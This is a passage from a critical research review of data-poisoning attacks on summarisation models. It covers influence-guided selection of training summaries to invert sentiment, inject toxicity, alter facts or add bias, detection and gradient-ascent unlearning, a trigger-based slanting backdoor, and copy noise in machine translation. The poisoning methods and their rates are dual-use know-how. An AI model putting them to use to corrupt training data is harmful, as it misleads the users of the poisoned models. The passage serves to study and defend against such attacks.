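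Even then the calculation is slow. Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, found a shortcut that Thota and Nilizadeh say inspired their own calculation. The exact method averages one matrix per training example and then inverts the average. DataInf inverts each matrix first, using a simple formula, and then averages the inverses. The results generally differ; for the numbers 1 and 4, the inverse of the average is 0.4, but the average of the inverses is 0.625. Kwon and colleagues proved a limit on the error that grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer. They therefore recommend DataInf for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. Thota and Nilizadeh don't mention using LoRA, so their estimates may have been rough.

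*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that such estimates are unreliable even with LoRA. The test was to find 20 harmful examples in the fine-tuning data of the language models Llama 2 and Mistral. When the data also held 20 harmless examples, the example that DataInf ranked as most influential on a harmful answer was itself harmful 92.5% of the time. With 230 harmless examples, this fell to 7% for Llama 2 and 10% for Mistral, compared with 8% for picking at random. A simpler method, which compared the models' internal representations of the examples, succeeded at least 96% of the time. Li and colleagues blame approximation errors, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and the more basic problem that a change in parameters need not produce a matching change in behaviour.

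These were larger models doing a different task, so the result doesn't show that the influence scores in the poisoning experiment were useless. In their 2026 follow-up, Thota and Nilizadeh use scores of the same kind to find poisoned examples. But in the 2024 experiment, they also calculated influence on the test set and then measured the attack on the same set. This tailored the choice of summaries to the documents used in the evaluation, so the attack might work less well on new ones.

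### Inverted sentiment, and its transfer between models

Thota and Nilizadeh detected inversion by matching sentences in each summary with sentences in the source and comparing their sentiment using a classifier. Poisoning 5% of the training data with inverted summaries had a slight effect, and poisoning 30% had a strong effect on all three models. The toxic summaries caused fewer inversions, which became noticeable at 15%. From that level on, the models' output had average toxicity scores between 0.5 and 0.7, close to those of the poisoned summaries.

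They also tested whether the poison transfers between models, by using one model's influence scores to choose which summaries to alter and then training a different model on the altered dataset. Each cell below gives the lowest and highest inversion rates across the six model pairings.

| Poison and dataset | 10% poisoned | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted, Multi-News | 18–59% | 64–80% | 83–89% | 86–91% | 88–94% |
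| Inverted, Multi-XScience | 6–13% | 34–64% | 75–81% | 81–86% | 84–88% |
| Toxic, Multi-News | 4–5% | 7–8% | 28–38% | 59–69% | 73–78% |
| Toxic, Multi-XScience | 2–5% | 4–7% | 11–36% | 53–69% | 74–83% |

The poison clearly transfers to other models, which isn't very surprising. An inverted summary demonstrates the behaviour the attacker wants, so any model that learns from its training data should pick it up, whichever model's scores guided the selection.

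The choice of which summaries to poison may still have mattered when there was little poison. With 10% of Multi-News poisoned, choosing them by T5's scores inverted 59% of BART's output and 55% of PEGASUS's, while choosing them by the other two models' scores never inverted more than 23%. At 30%, the gap had almost closed. T5's scores may have been better for choosing targets, but the difference could also be chance, as Thota and Nilizadeh mention no repeated runs.

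Thota and Nilizadeh describe T5 as the most robust model, but when they trained T5 and PEGASUS on the summaries chosen with BART's scores, T5's inversion rate was higher than PEGASUS's at every level of poisoning with inverted summaries. The percentages are also hard to interpret. They are supposed to be shares of the summaries in a test set of 2,000, so each should be a multiple of 0.05, but none of the 120 figures in the full table is. They may be shares of sentences or some kind of average.

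### The evidence for copying

Thota and Nilizadeh report that BART began to favour copied phrases when 7.5% of its training data (150 examples) was poisoned. For T5 and PEGASUS, the shift began at 10% (200 examples). Both levels are low. At 10%, no more than 13% of the output was inverted in the transfer tests on Multi-XScience, so the copying appears to have begun at about the same time as the intended effect, or before it. BART's shift began only 50 examples earlier than the others, which could easily be chance.

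The paper describes a shift from paraphrasing to copying only for the inverted summaries. It doesn't report whether toxic summaries also led to copying, and its transfer tests don't measure copying.

The claim rests on the sentence-similarity score, which can rise when a model merely paraphrases its source more closely. Thota and Nilizadeh plot the result as the percentage of summaries that became extractive. This requires a cut-off score above which a summary counts as extractive, and they don't state one. A cut-off of 0.8 might include many ordinary paraphrases, while 0.99 would include few. A small rise in the scores may also have pushed many summaries just over the cut-off, which would make a modest change look dramatic on the graph.

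They report no exact-match measure, such as density, the novel n-gram rate or the whole-sentence copying rate. They could easily have calculated any of these from the summaries they already had.

The inversion rates are also hard to reconcile with copying, because a sentence copied word for word keeps its sentiment. In the transfer tests on Multi-News with 30% poison, inversion rates were 83% to 89%. If most summaries at that level were also extractive, many must have mixed copied sentences with inverted ones, or contained source sentences with a word or two changed to reverse the sentiment, which the similarity score barely distinguishes from copies.

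How much the clean models copied is also uncertain. In a separate part of the paper, on input tampering, Thota and Nilizadeh checked how often summaries included the source's opening sentences. Before tampering, BART's summaries included them 87% of the time on Multi-News and 73% on Multi-XScience. If the researchers counted only exact copies, BART was already copying heavily without poisoning. But their outline of the method mentions cosine similarity, so they may have counted paraphrases too.

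The experiment also lacks two controls that would help explain the shift. The first is a model trained on harmlessly rewritten summaries. GPT-3.5 changed the sentiment of the references, but it may also have changed their style. If a model trained on GPT-3.5's neutral paraphrases also became more extractive, the inverted sentiment would not be the cause. The second is a model whose poisoned examples were chosen at random, which would show whether selecting examples by influence score affected the result.

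### Two printed summaries

Thota and Nilizadeh print two very different outputs from poisoned models. One, about a theft of rare books, comes from a model trained on Multi-News with 10% of the summaries inverted. The clean model's summary describes the theft straightforwardly. The poisoned model inserts negations almost everywhere, writing that the thieves "did not cut holes in the roof" and that the gang "did not place the rare books into holdalls". It also quotes a book dealer and adds that the dealer "does not tell Sky News" this.

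The model that wrote this summary seems to have learned to take a sentence and negate it, which it could plausibly have picked up from summaries that GPT-3.5 inverted while keeping their sentences intact. The source article is not printed alongside, so we can't tell how many of the sentences are copies apart from the "not". If many are, the summary would count as highly extractive by the similarity score.

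The other output is much better evidence of copying. Nine of its ten sentences appear word for word in the printed source, and the tenth leaves out two words. The printed source has eleven sentences, so the model dropped one, and it changed the order of some others. None of the sentences is inverted. Density and the whole-sentence copying rate would both be very high for this summary, so at least one poisoned model did copy in the ordinary sense. Thota and Nilizadeh don't say which model it was or how much of its training data they had poisoned, and one example chosen to illustrate an effect can't show how common it was.

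The clean model's summary of the same article is more abstractive but poor. It blames two people for something that, according to the source, others did to them. It adds personal details missing from the printed source, and it names someone and then says that person has not been named. The printed source seems to be abridged, so some of the details may come from an omitted part, but the misplaced blame contradicts the text that is there. The summary also copies two source sentences in full, so the clean model was not purely abstractive either.

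The poisoned model's summary is the more reliable of the two, which fits the link between copying and factual consistency in expert ratings of summaries. But both summaries misplace a closing quotation mark, so a comment by the article's writer appears to come from a person the article quotes. A model can therefore misreport who said a sentence even when it copies every word.

### Influence-guided changes in later experiments

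Two papers from 2026 give a better idea of how useful influence scores are for changing a model's behaviour. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues included the random control that the summarisation experiment lacked. They tried to make four open models of up to 7 billion parameters more or less willing to decline questions that have no reliable answer. Rewriting the responses in 2.5% of the fine-tuning data had a larger and more lasting effect when they chose the examples by influence score than when they chose them at random. Deleting the examples chosen by influence score, or doubling their weight, had weak and inconsistent effects.

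Thota and Nilizadeh also rewrote their chosen examples, so influence scores may well have strengthened their attack. But Luo and colleagues found that rewriting random examples can have a large effect too. In a further test, they rewrote responses to make a model comply with harmful requests. The model's score on one safety benchmark fell from 0.84 to 0.63 with random examples, and to 0.42 or 0.58 with influential ones, depending on which end of the influence ranking they came from. On another benchmark, it fell from 0.79 to 0.35 with random examples, and to 0.33 or 0.47 with influential ones. The choice of examples therefore sometimes makes little difference, and poisoning 150 random summaries might have produced the same shift in BART.

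In their experiments on unanswerable questions, Luo and colleagues found that the changes were mostly confined to the kinds of question they had targeted, with no substantial sign that general abilities had declined. Rewritten training examples therefore don't always have broad side effects, which makes the reported shift to copying more surprising.

Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, tried something more ambitious. They made small edits to existing training examples so that a model would learn a behaviour that the examples do not openly demonstrate. For this they used a version of the influence function that estimates the effect of changing an example's content by a small amount *δ*, in a training set of *n* examples:

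$$\Delta\theta \approx -\frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\big[\nabla_z \nabla_\theta L(z)\big]\,\delta$$

The term in brackets describes how the example's effect on the parameters changes as its content changes. An attacker can use this to look for the edit that moves the parameters in the most useful direction.

Rosser and colleagues edited 100 of the 45,000 pictures used to train a small image classifier, to try to make it put a given test picture into a class they chose. The classifier gave the chosen class a higher probability in all 2,000 experiments and ranked it first in 37% of them, up from 10%. The edits worked much better than random noise of the same size. When they trained a different type of network on the edited pictures, the effect was weaker and less consistent, though in some cases it was nearly as strong.

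The results for language were much weaker. Rosser and colleagues tried to make a small model trained on children's stories prefer one animal's name to another by changing about 10% of the tokens in each of 100 stories. The chosen animal's probability rose more than those of untargeted animals, but it overtook the original animal's in only about 0.1% of the places where it could have. They trained the model on the edited stories for only the last 1,000 steps. In their image experiments the effect faded with longer training, and they say there is no good evidence that attacks like theirs would survive a full training run.

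They also trained a small model to encrypt text by shifting each letter a set number of places along the alphabet, and tried to make it use the wrong shift. In one case the edits clearly raised the probability of the wrong shift, but the model still gave a high probability to the right one. Across 1,517 experiments of this kind, the attack worked mainly by amplifying patterns the model had already learned.

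Thota and Nilizadeh don't explain why their models started to copy, and leave the question to future work. If training on altered data tends to amplify existing behaviours, copying is an obvious candidate, because pretrained summarisation models can already do it. *Infusion* supports this idea only indirectly, since Rosser and colleagues did not study summarisation and designed their edits to hide the target behaviour, whereas the inverted summaries show it openly.

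## Nine models poisoned and repaired, 2026

In 2026, Thota and Nilizadeh tested the shift towards copying on a much larger scale and tried to reverse it. They fine-tuned nine models on six datasets of news, encyclopedic text and scientific papers. Four of the models are encoder-decoders: BART-Large, T5-Small, PEGASUS-Large and FLAN-T5-Large. The other five are decoder-only language models from the LLaMA, Qwen, Mistral and Vicuna families, the largest with 13 billion parameters. The training sets ranged from 2,000 examples, as in 2024, to 30,000. Thota and Nilizadeh kept the test documents out of the influence calculation, which removes one weakness of the earlier experiment.

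### Four poisons and a higher similarity score

Two of the poisons, inverted sentiment and toxicity, came from the 2024 experiment. The language model GPT-5-mini created the two new ones by making small edits to the reference summaries. The factual poison changes a single detail, such as a name, place, date or number, and keeps the wording and length about the same. The bias poison changes how a summary portrays a demographic group, for example by swapping pronouns or altering a remark about someone's competence. If a summary mentioned no such group, GPT-5-mini added or changed a short phrase to introduce a slant.

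Thota and Nilizadeh again measured copying with the sentence-similarity score. Before poisoning, the encoder-decoder models scored 0.68–0.71 and the decoder-only models 0.59–0.63. Poisoning 10% of the training data raised scores to 0.77–0.90. Toxicity and altered facts raised scores most, followed by inverted sentiment and bias. After the repair, scores fell to 0.62–0.74.

All four poisons therefore moved the score in the same direction, in both kinds of model. This is better evidence of a real change than the 2024 experiment gave, but it is still not clear evidence of copying. If half of a model's summary sentences became exact copies, scoring 1, and the rest stayed at 0.70, the average would be 0.85. The average could also reach 0.85 if the model copied nothing but paraphrased every sentence more closely. Thota and Nilizadeh again report no exact-match measure, such as density, that would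 distinguish the two cases.

The effect of the factual poison is the most surprising, because a reference summary with one wrong date is almost as abstractive as the original and so hardly favours copying any more than the original does. This effect also makes it less likely that the 2024 result was a reaction to a change in writing style when GPT-3.5 rewrote the references, because editing a single fact changes the style very little.

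The toxic poison is also puzzling because, in the 2024 version, it adds abuse to the end of a summary, and abuse should resemble nothing in an ordinary source. A summary with four copied sentences scoring 1 each and an abusive fifth scoring 0.2 would average only 0.84. If the toxic poison pushed average scores towards the top of the range, most of the summaries probably contained no abuse. That is plausible at 10% poison, because in 2024 Thota and Nilizadeh reported a marked rise in toxic output only from 15% upwards. The shift towards copying may therefore have appeared before the abuse that the poison was meant to teach.

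### Finding the poison and unlearning it

The repair is a form of unlearning, which means updating a trained model to remove the effect of chosen examples without training it again from the start. It has four steps:

1. Estimate the influence of every training example with DataInf, and rank the examples by the size of the estimate, ignoring its sign.
2. Keep the top 20% as candidates.
3. Run four checks on each candidate and flag it if it fails any of them.
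4. Update the model to raise its loss on the flagged examples.

Each check in step 3 targets one poison. A sentiment classifier flags a summary that is positive when its source is negative, or the reverse. Llama Guard, a safety model, checks for toxic content. AlignScore, a program that estimates how well a source supports a summary, flags summaries with low support. The bias check counts negative descriptions near each mention of a demographic group and flags a large gap between groups. This check could easily miss a summary whose only change is to turn a female manager into a male one, since neither version describes anyone negatively.

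Step 4 is called gradient ascent. Ordinary training subtracts the gradient of the loss from the parameters, whereas gradient ascent adds it:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha \sum_{(D,s)\in B_t} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(D, s; \theta_t)$$

*B*<sub>*t*</sub> is a batch of 16 flagged document-summary pairs, and the step size *α* is 10<sup>−5</sup>. The process runs for at most 50 steps. Every 10 steps, the program measures ROUGE-1 on 500 clean validation documents. If the score is below 95% of its original value, the program stops and restores the previous saved version of the model.

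This stopping rule detects damage to the model, but it doesn't show whether the poison is gone. Some of the settings are also inconsistent, so another team would have to guess how much unlearning to do. Thota and Nilizadeh describe the step size as a tenth of the fine-tuning rate, but the fine-tuning rate they give, 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, makes it half. Fifty batches of 16 cover 800 examples, less than one pass through the roughly 1,000 that they typically flag. Yet they also describe about 50,000 updates, which would mean 50 passes, and estimate that the work takes 30 to 40 minutes. Elsewhere they report 14 minutes.

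A more basic problem is that the loss covers every token of a summary. If one date in a 50-token summary is wrong, raising the loss also discourages the correct wording around it. That wording is often a paraphrase, so if gradient ascent affected style at all, it could be expected to make a model less abstractive. It's not obvious why the similarity score fell instead.

Marking the faulty words would avoid part of this problem. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization* (2025) studied summaries with labelled unfaithful passages. Gradient ascent made language models more faithful to their sources, but unlikelihood training, which directly penalises the probability of unwanted tokens, improved faithfulness more.

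### The size of the recovery

Suppose a model has a similarity score of 0.70 before poisoning, 0.85 after it and 0.71 after the repair. The repair has undone 0.14 of the 0.15 rise:

$$\frac{0.85 - 0.71}{0.85 - 0.70} = 0.93$$

Thota and Nilizadeh report a recovery of 92–96% on the similarity score, with remaining differences typically below 0.02. They don't give a formula for this percentage, and the calculation above doesn't fit the score ranges they report. The model with the lowest clean score, 0.59, ended at least 0.03 higher, because no model scored below 0.62 after the repair. Even if poisoning had raised it to 0.90, the highest score reported, its recovery would be 0.28 out of 0.31, or 90%. The model that scored 0.74 after the repair had a clean score of at most 0.71, so its recovery was at most 84%.

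The reported percentages may be averages that don't show these cases. They could also be the clean score divided by the repaired one, since 0.71 divided by 0.74 is 96% and 0.59 divided by 0.62 is 95%. That measure would greatly overstate recovery, because a model that rose from 0.70 to 0.85 and received no repair would count as 82% recovered.

A separate rate measures recovery from the behaviour that each poison was meant to cause. At 10% poison it averaged 85%, and ROUGE-1 fell by only 0.004 on its scale from 0 to 1. Thota and Nilizadeh define the rate as the share of poisoned training examples that the model has "recovered" from, but they judge recovery by the model's behaviour on new documents. These don't correspond to particular training examples, so it is unclear what the 85% measures.

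### Detection figures that don't add up

The repair can work only on the poison it finds. Thota and Nilizadeh report the share of the poison that lay in the top 20% of the influence ranking, and the share that the checks then caught. The second share, called recall, should never exceed the first, because the checks only remove candidates. But recall is higher for every combination of model and poison, by 7 to 13 percentage points.

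| Model and poison | Share of poison in the top 20% | Reported recall | Recall if it counts only the poison in the top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, inverted sentiment | 86% | 93% | 80% |
| BART, altered facts | 81% | 90% | 73% |
| LLaMA-3, toxicity | 80% | 92% | 74% |
| Vicuna, bias | 71% | 84% | 60% |

The last column assumes that the reported recall is the share of poisoned candidates that the checks caught, rather than the share of all poisoned examples. This is the most natural way to reconcile the numbers, although it contradicts Thota and Nilizadeh's definition. In a training set of 10,000 with 1,000 poisoned examples, the BART sentiment figures would mean that 860 poisoned examples reached the candidate list and the checks caught about 800 of them, leaving about 200 poisoned examples in the data. For Vicuna and the bias poison, about 400 would remain.

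Undetected poisoned examples affect the comparison with retraining, in which a developer deletes the flagged examples and fine-tunes the model again. Thota and Nilizadeh report a recovery rate of exactly 100% for retraining on all four poisons. But Schoepf and Foster (2024) note in *Potion* that retraining fails when undetected poison remains in the data, because the model relearns the bad behaviour. They studied backdoors, which may need fewer poisoned examples than an attack without a trigger, so a few missed examples might do little harm in Thota and Nilizadeh's tests. Even so, a perfect score for every poison is hard to believe, since a clean model will occasionally fail an automatic check. Thota and Nilizadeh may have used retraining as the benchmark and set its score to 100%.

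Unlearning also saves little time in the main comparison. It takes 14 minutes and retraining takes 18, but both first require the developer to find the poison using the influence calculation, which takes another 14 minutes. Unlearning therefore takes 28 minutes in total instead of 32, an eighth less, and leaves about 15% of the bad behaviour in place.

Unlearning would save substantial time on larger decoder-only models. For these, Thota and Nilizadeh report about three hours for the influence calculation, eight minutes for unlearning and several hours for retraining. These figures conflict with their main comparison, which they describe as an average over all nine models. If three of the nine took two hours to retrain, the average would be at least 40 minutes, not 18.

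Unlearning did better than the other shortcuts tested. SISA came closest, recovering 76% in 22 minutes. It trains separate models on separate parts of the data and retrains only those whose part contained poisoned examples. Removing the 5% of neurons that responded most to the poisoned examples took eight minutes but recovered only 70% and lowered ROUGE more. The study did not include the simpler option of fine-tuning the poisoned model further on the remaining examples.

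### Gradient ascent in other experiments

Other researchers have had much less success with gradient ascent. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods, using a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the original training compute. No method fully removed the poison in every test. Gradient ascent helped against some attacks on an image classifier, but not on GPT-2, a language model they had trained to judge film reviews.

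In one of these attacks, poison had lowered the image classifier's accuracy to between 70% and 82%. Gradient ascent reduced it to 10%, no better than guessing among the ten classes. Ordinary training on the clean examples then raised it to between 83% and 88%, depending on the amount of poison and the length of training. But the same approach usually failed against subtler attacks. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poison moves a model's parameters in directions that training on clean data does little to reverse.

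Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, compared image classifiers after unlearning with classifiers trained without the unwanted examples. In most runs, gradient ascent either barely changed the model or broke it. A few runs with small sets of examples appeared to succeed, but only with the right learning rate and stopping point, which a developer could not reliably choose in advance. The researchers attribute the failures to patterns that the unwanted examples share with the rest of the data, because a model that forgets those patterns gets worse at everything that depends on them.

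This objection applies strongly to the factual poison, since an altered summary differs from a good one in only one detail. Thota and Nilizadeh assume that poisoned examples are distinct enough that gradient ascent barely affects clean performance, and they cite the small loss in ROUGE as support. But ROUGE can stay nearly constant even when a model's behaviour changes a great deal.

Unlearning can also replace one fault with another. Zhao et al. (2026), in *Don't Shift the Trigger*, found that plain gradient ascent redirected the effect of a classifier's backdoor to other classes instead of removing it. The poisons in the summarisation experiment have no trigger, so the same thing may not happen there. Still, Thota and Nilizadeh's recovery rate measures only the behaviour that each poison targeted, so it would miss a new fault of a different kind.

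These results make the reported recovery of 85% across nine models and four poisons surprising, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat the experiment. They don't rule out that recovery, because the tasks were different and 50 small steps may not cause serious damage.

### Testing a model without its training data

Thota and Nilizadeh devised a black-box test for developers who download a finished model and may have no training data to search. The test needs only the model's output. They alter the first one to three sentences of a document and check whether those sentences drop out of the summary. The 11 kinds of alterations include misspellings, synonyms, paraphrases and changes of order. In one example, they replace a letter in "silicon" with a lookalike from another alphabet, and the summary no longer mentions the new silicon design that the article is about.

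If *E* is the share of opening sentences missing from the summaries, the sensitivity score is

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{E_{\text{tampered}} - E_{\text{original}}}{E_{\text{original}}}$$

A model scores 3 if it normally omits 10% of opening sentences but omits 40% after tampering. Clean models averaged 3.0, with a standard deviation of 1.5. At 10% poison, models averaged 8.2 with inverted sentiment and 8.7 with toxicity. At 50% poison, the averages were between 10.4 and 10.9.

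Thota and Nilizadeh say they flag a model if its score is at least two standard deviations above the clean average, which would be 6.0, but they use a threshold of 7.5, which is three standard deviations above it. They report that at 7.5 the test caught every poisoned model and flagged no clean ones. At 6.0 it would have flagged about one clean model in 20.

The maximum possible score depends on how often the model normally omits opening sentences. A model can't omit more than 100% of them, so it can reach 7.5 only if it normally omits less than 12%. In 2024, Thota and Nilizadeh reported how often unpoisoned versions of BART, T5 and PEGASUS included opening sentences on two datasets. The omission rates ranged from 12.6% to 30.8%. With those normal rates, a model that omitted every opening sentence after tampering would score between 2.2 and 6.9, and the test would classify it as clean.

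A poisoned model could still cross the threshold if poisoning made it use the opening sentences of untampered text more often. Suppose two models both omit 51% of opening sentences after tampering, but one normally omits 12% and the other 6%. Their scores are 3.25 and 7.5. The second model scores higher because it relies more on the opening of untampered text, not because it is more fragile in absolute terms. The high scores of poisoned models may therefore partly reflect stronger lead bias, which would fit a shift towards copying the start of an article.

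The 2024 figures also suggest that one threshold won't suit every dataset. With the same formula, unpoisoned BART averages 5.4 on Multi-News and 2.0 on Multi-XScience across the 11 kinds of tampering. To judge whether a score is unusual, a developer would need scores from clean models on similar documents.

### Attackers who know about the defences

Thota and Nilizadeh also tried to defeat their own defences. In one test they spread the poison evenly over examples of high, medium and low influence, and in another they mixed all four poisons in one dataset. In the black-box test, they moved the tampering to the middle and end of the documents. They call this an adaptive attack, although the person running the test would normally decide where to tamper.

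| Test, at 10% poison | Precision | Recall | Recovery | Sensitivity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poison | 89.2% | 90.4% | 90.5% | 8.5 |
| Poison spread across influence levels | 84.6% | 73.8% | 89.2% | 8.1 |
| All four poisons mixed | 87.3% | 85.9% | 90.8% | 9.3 |
| Tampering away from the opening | – | – | – | 8.2 |

Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned. Spreading the poison made it harder to find. In the main results, the ordinary attack mostly poisoned examples that were already influential, and the defence then looked for influential examples, so an attacker who chose examples at random would be harder to catch.

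If the influence rankings had stayed the same after poisoning, only about a third of the spread-out poison could have been in the top 20%. The reported recall of 74% suggests that altering a summary makes it more influential, perhaps because the altered summary conflicts with what the model learns from the clean examples. This is encouraging for the defence if the recall figure is right.

The recovery rates are harder to accept. The defence missed about a quarter of the spread-out poison and a tenth of the ordinary poison, yet recovery was only 1.3 points lower for the spread-out poison. Recovery from ordinary poison was also 90.5% in this test but 85% in the main comparison, although both used the same proportion of poison and, according to Thota and Nilizadeh, the same models and datasets.

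The last row weakens their explanation of the black-box test. They argue that poisoned models become unusually dependent on the opening of a document. If so, tampering elsewhere should matter less, but it raised the score almost as much as tampering with the opening. They conclude that the fragility extends beyond the opening. Nobody tried to keep a poisoned model abstractive in these tests, so the results don't show whether an attacker could avoid the shift towards copying.

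### A reworded earthquake report, and the lack of replication

Thota and Nilizadeh print one summary from a model they poisoned by training it on Multi-News with 10% of the summaries inverted. The source describes an earthquake in Turkey that killed at least 47 people and forced thousands to spend a freezing night outdoors. In the model's summary, the earthquake is minor and brings "positive developments", and thousands of people "enjoy outdoor camping experiences".

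This summary is false, but it isn't extractive. Its longest copied spans, "central Turkey" and "rescue teams", are two words long, and its density is about 0.4. The clean model's summary of the same report copies "at least 47 people" and "search for survivors", and has a density of about 1.7. In this example, poisoning made the model copy less. One summary can't overturn an average over many documents, but it is odd that the only poisoned output given shows the opposite of the reported shift.

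The same two researchers ran both experiments that report the shift, and no other group appears to have replicated it. The second experiment usefully extends the first to new models and poisons, but it still relies on sentence similarity, which was the first's main weakness.

Other researchers have manipulated summarisation models without looking for copying. *Spinning Language Models* (2021) describes versions of BART that give a summary a chosen slant when the source contains a trigger word. In the version with a positive slant, the share of summaries that a classifier rated positive rose from 41% to 65%, while ROUGE-1 fell only from 41.7 to 40.2. One printed summary calls an escaped lion "badass", a word that probably didn't come from the news report. The evaluation used ROUGE and classifiers, neither of which would reveal a moderate rise in copying. The training also differed, because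 an extra term in the loss rewarded the slant directly.

The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes another attack on summarisation and text completion, in which poisoning 1–10% of the data caused lasting misbehaviour in T5-Small and GPT-2. Its account covers the attack's success and the failure of standard filters, but not copying. An independent test of the shift need not take much compute, since T5-Small is a small model and the 2024 experiment used only 2,000 training examples per dataset.

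## Copied sentences in machine translation training data

The reported shift is hard to explain because the poisoned summaries in both experiments were not copies of their sources. Machine translation is a simpler case, since its training data did contain copies. In some sentence pairs, known as copy noise, the "translation" is just the source sentence repeated, often because the pair came from a partly translated website.

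Copying is also much easier to identify in translation. A summary that repeats a source sentence may be perfectly good, but a German sentence is almost never a correct English translation, so a researcher can simply count the outputs that match their inputs. The usual quality score reacts strongly too. BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy) compares a translation with a human reference:

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times B \times (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

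Here *p*<sub>*n*</sub> is the share of the output's *n*-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and *B* is a penalty for output shorter than the reference. A sentence left in German shares hardly any word sequences with an English reference, so it scores close to zero. When a summariser copies, its ROUGE score does not drop in this way.

The two main experiments date from 2018. They used recurrent and convolutional networks, which transformers have since largely replaced.

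### German sentences left in German

In *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, Khayrallah and Koehn (2018) doubled a clean German–English training set by adding raw text from the web, and the BLEU score of their neural system fell from 27.2 to 17.3. An older phrase-based system trained on the same data improved slightly. Of the 200 web pairs they read, 41% matched sentences that were not translations of each other, and only 4% were untranslated.

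They then tested each kind of fault separately. For copy noise, they took German sentences from the clean corpus, paired each with itself, and added these pairs to the training data. They report amounts relative to the clean corpus, so "20%" means one copied pair for every five genuine pairs, or one sixth of the mixture.

| Copies added, relative to the clean corpus | Share of the mixture | BLEU, neural system | BLEU, phrase-based system |
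|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 27.2 | 24.0 |
| 5% | 4.8% | 17.6 | 23.8 |
| 10% | 9.1% | 11.2 | 23.9 |
| 20% | 16.7% | 5.6 | 23.8 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 3.2 | 23.4 |
| 100% | 50% | 3.2 | 21.1 |

With copied sentences at 20% in the training data, 60% of the neural system's outputs were identical to the German input. At 10%, 57% of outputs were fewer edits away from the source than from the reference, so many were at least partial copies. No phrase-based system copied more than one sentence in the test set.

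The difference probably arises because a phrase-based system assembles its output from short stored phrases. It is unlikely to leave any one phrase in German, and those low probabilities multiply over a sentence. A neural model bases each word on all the words it has already produced, so if its output starts in German, it will probably continue in German.

The other faults did far less damage, even when there were as many faulty pairs as clean ones. Mismatched sentences lowered the neural system's BLEU to 25.3. Pairs with English on both sides lowered it only to 26.9, presumably because the system learned to copy English but was given only German to translate. Pairs that translated German into French lowered it to 25.0, and 6.7% of the outputs were in French. Khayrallah and Koehn were surprised that this figure was so low, and suggest the reason is that the French pairs came from a different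 kind of text than the test sentences. The untranslated German sentences came from the clean corpus, so nothing about a sentence indicated whether to translate it or copy it.

Khayrallah and Koehn also tracked quality during training. With copies in the data, BLEU on held-out sentences rose at first and then fell, which they interpret as overfitting to the copied pairs. But the system had not merely memorised those pairs, since it also copied sentences it had never seen. *Using Monolingual Data in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) likewise reports that a model trained partly on copies learned to copy unseen sentences "with no difficulty". (That experiment copied target-language sentences onto the source side, to make use of text that had no translation.)

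### The effect of one copy in a hundred

Much smaller amounts of copy noise can matter. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) discovered this partly by accident in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*. They drew many translations of a few sentences from an English–French model and plotted each translation's probability against its BLEU score. One cluster, with extremely high probabilities and extremely low scores, consisted of near-perfect copies of an English sentence about a television series.

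They then looked for copies in two standard training sets, English–German and English–French. They counted a pair as a copy if at least half of the distinct words across its two sentences appeared in both, ignoring punctuation and numbers. By this measure, between 1.1% and 2.0% of the training pairs were copies. With beam search, copies made up a larger share of the English–French model's outputs, rising from 2.9% with a beam of five to 3.5% with a beam of 20.

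To test whether the copies caused poor translations, Ott and colleagues took English–German news commentary that contained no copies, replaced a chosen share of the translations with copies of the source, and trained new models on the result. Replacing 1% of the translations lowered BLEU by 3.3 points with a beam of 20. Replacing 10% cut BLEU by more than half with every beam width they tried, though not with greedy decoding.

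### When copying becomes the most likely output

Faulty training isn't needed to explain these results. Suppose a share *e* of the training targets are copies, and the rest are spread evenly over *N* good translations of each sentence. A model that learns these proportions perfectly gives the copy a probability of *e* and each good translation a probability of (1 − *e*)/*N*. The copy is the single most likely output if

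$$e > \frac{1-e}{N} \qquad\text{or, equivalently,}\qquad N > \frac{1-e}{e}$$

If 1% of the training pairs are copies, the copy becomes the most likely output once a sentence has more than 0.99/0.01 = 99 equally good translations. With 200 such translations, each has a probability of about 0.5%, half that of the copy. Sampling from the model would still produce a correct translation 99% of the time, but searching for its most likely output would always return the copy.

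A sentence can easily have more than a hundred translations, since seven independent choices between two equally good wordings give 128. Ott and colleagues report that even the short formula "The President cut off the speaker", which appears almost 800 times in the English–French training data, has 36 different translations there.

In practice, some translations are much more common than others, so a sentence needs more alternatives before the copy is more likely than the most common translation. If every choice between two wordings is split 70 to 30, the most common translation after seven choices still accounts for 8% of the good ones, well above the copy's share. The copy becomes more likely only after 13 such choices. Copy noise should therefore do more harm to long sentences, and less to those with one conventional translation.

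The same formula fits the larger doses in the German–English experiment, where the threshold is the number of clean pairs per copy, which is 20 at the 5% level and five at the 20% level. Most sentences have more than five plausible translations, yet only 60% of outputs were exact copies at the 20% level. This gap is understandable because translations are not equally likely, a trained network fits its data imperfectly, and beam search can miss the most likely output.

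Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, generalise the argument to noise that is spread evenly over *M* bad outputs. One of these becomes the most likely output when

$$\frac{N}{M} > \frac{1-e}{e}$$

Copying is the case *M* = 1, because each source sentence has only one exact copy. For mismatched pairs, *M* is very large, because the wrong target could be almost any sentence. The noise is then divided among so many targets that no single wrong one is nearly as likely as a good translation. This would explain why Khayrallah and Koehn found that mismatched sentences did little harm.

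Ott and colleagues point out that even a model that matched the training data exactly could return a copy of the source sentence. *Making the Most of your Model* (Yoshida, 2023) applies this point to Ott and colleagues' figure of 1% noise. Removing the copies from the training data would solve the problem, but training such a model for longer or making it larger would not, as long as the data stayed the same and the decoder looked for the most likely output.

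### Greedy decoding, beam search and sampling

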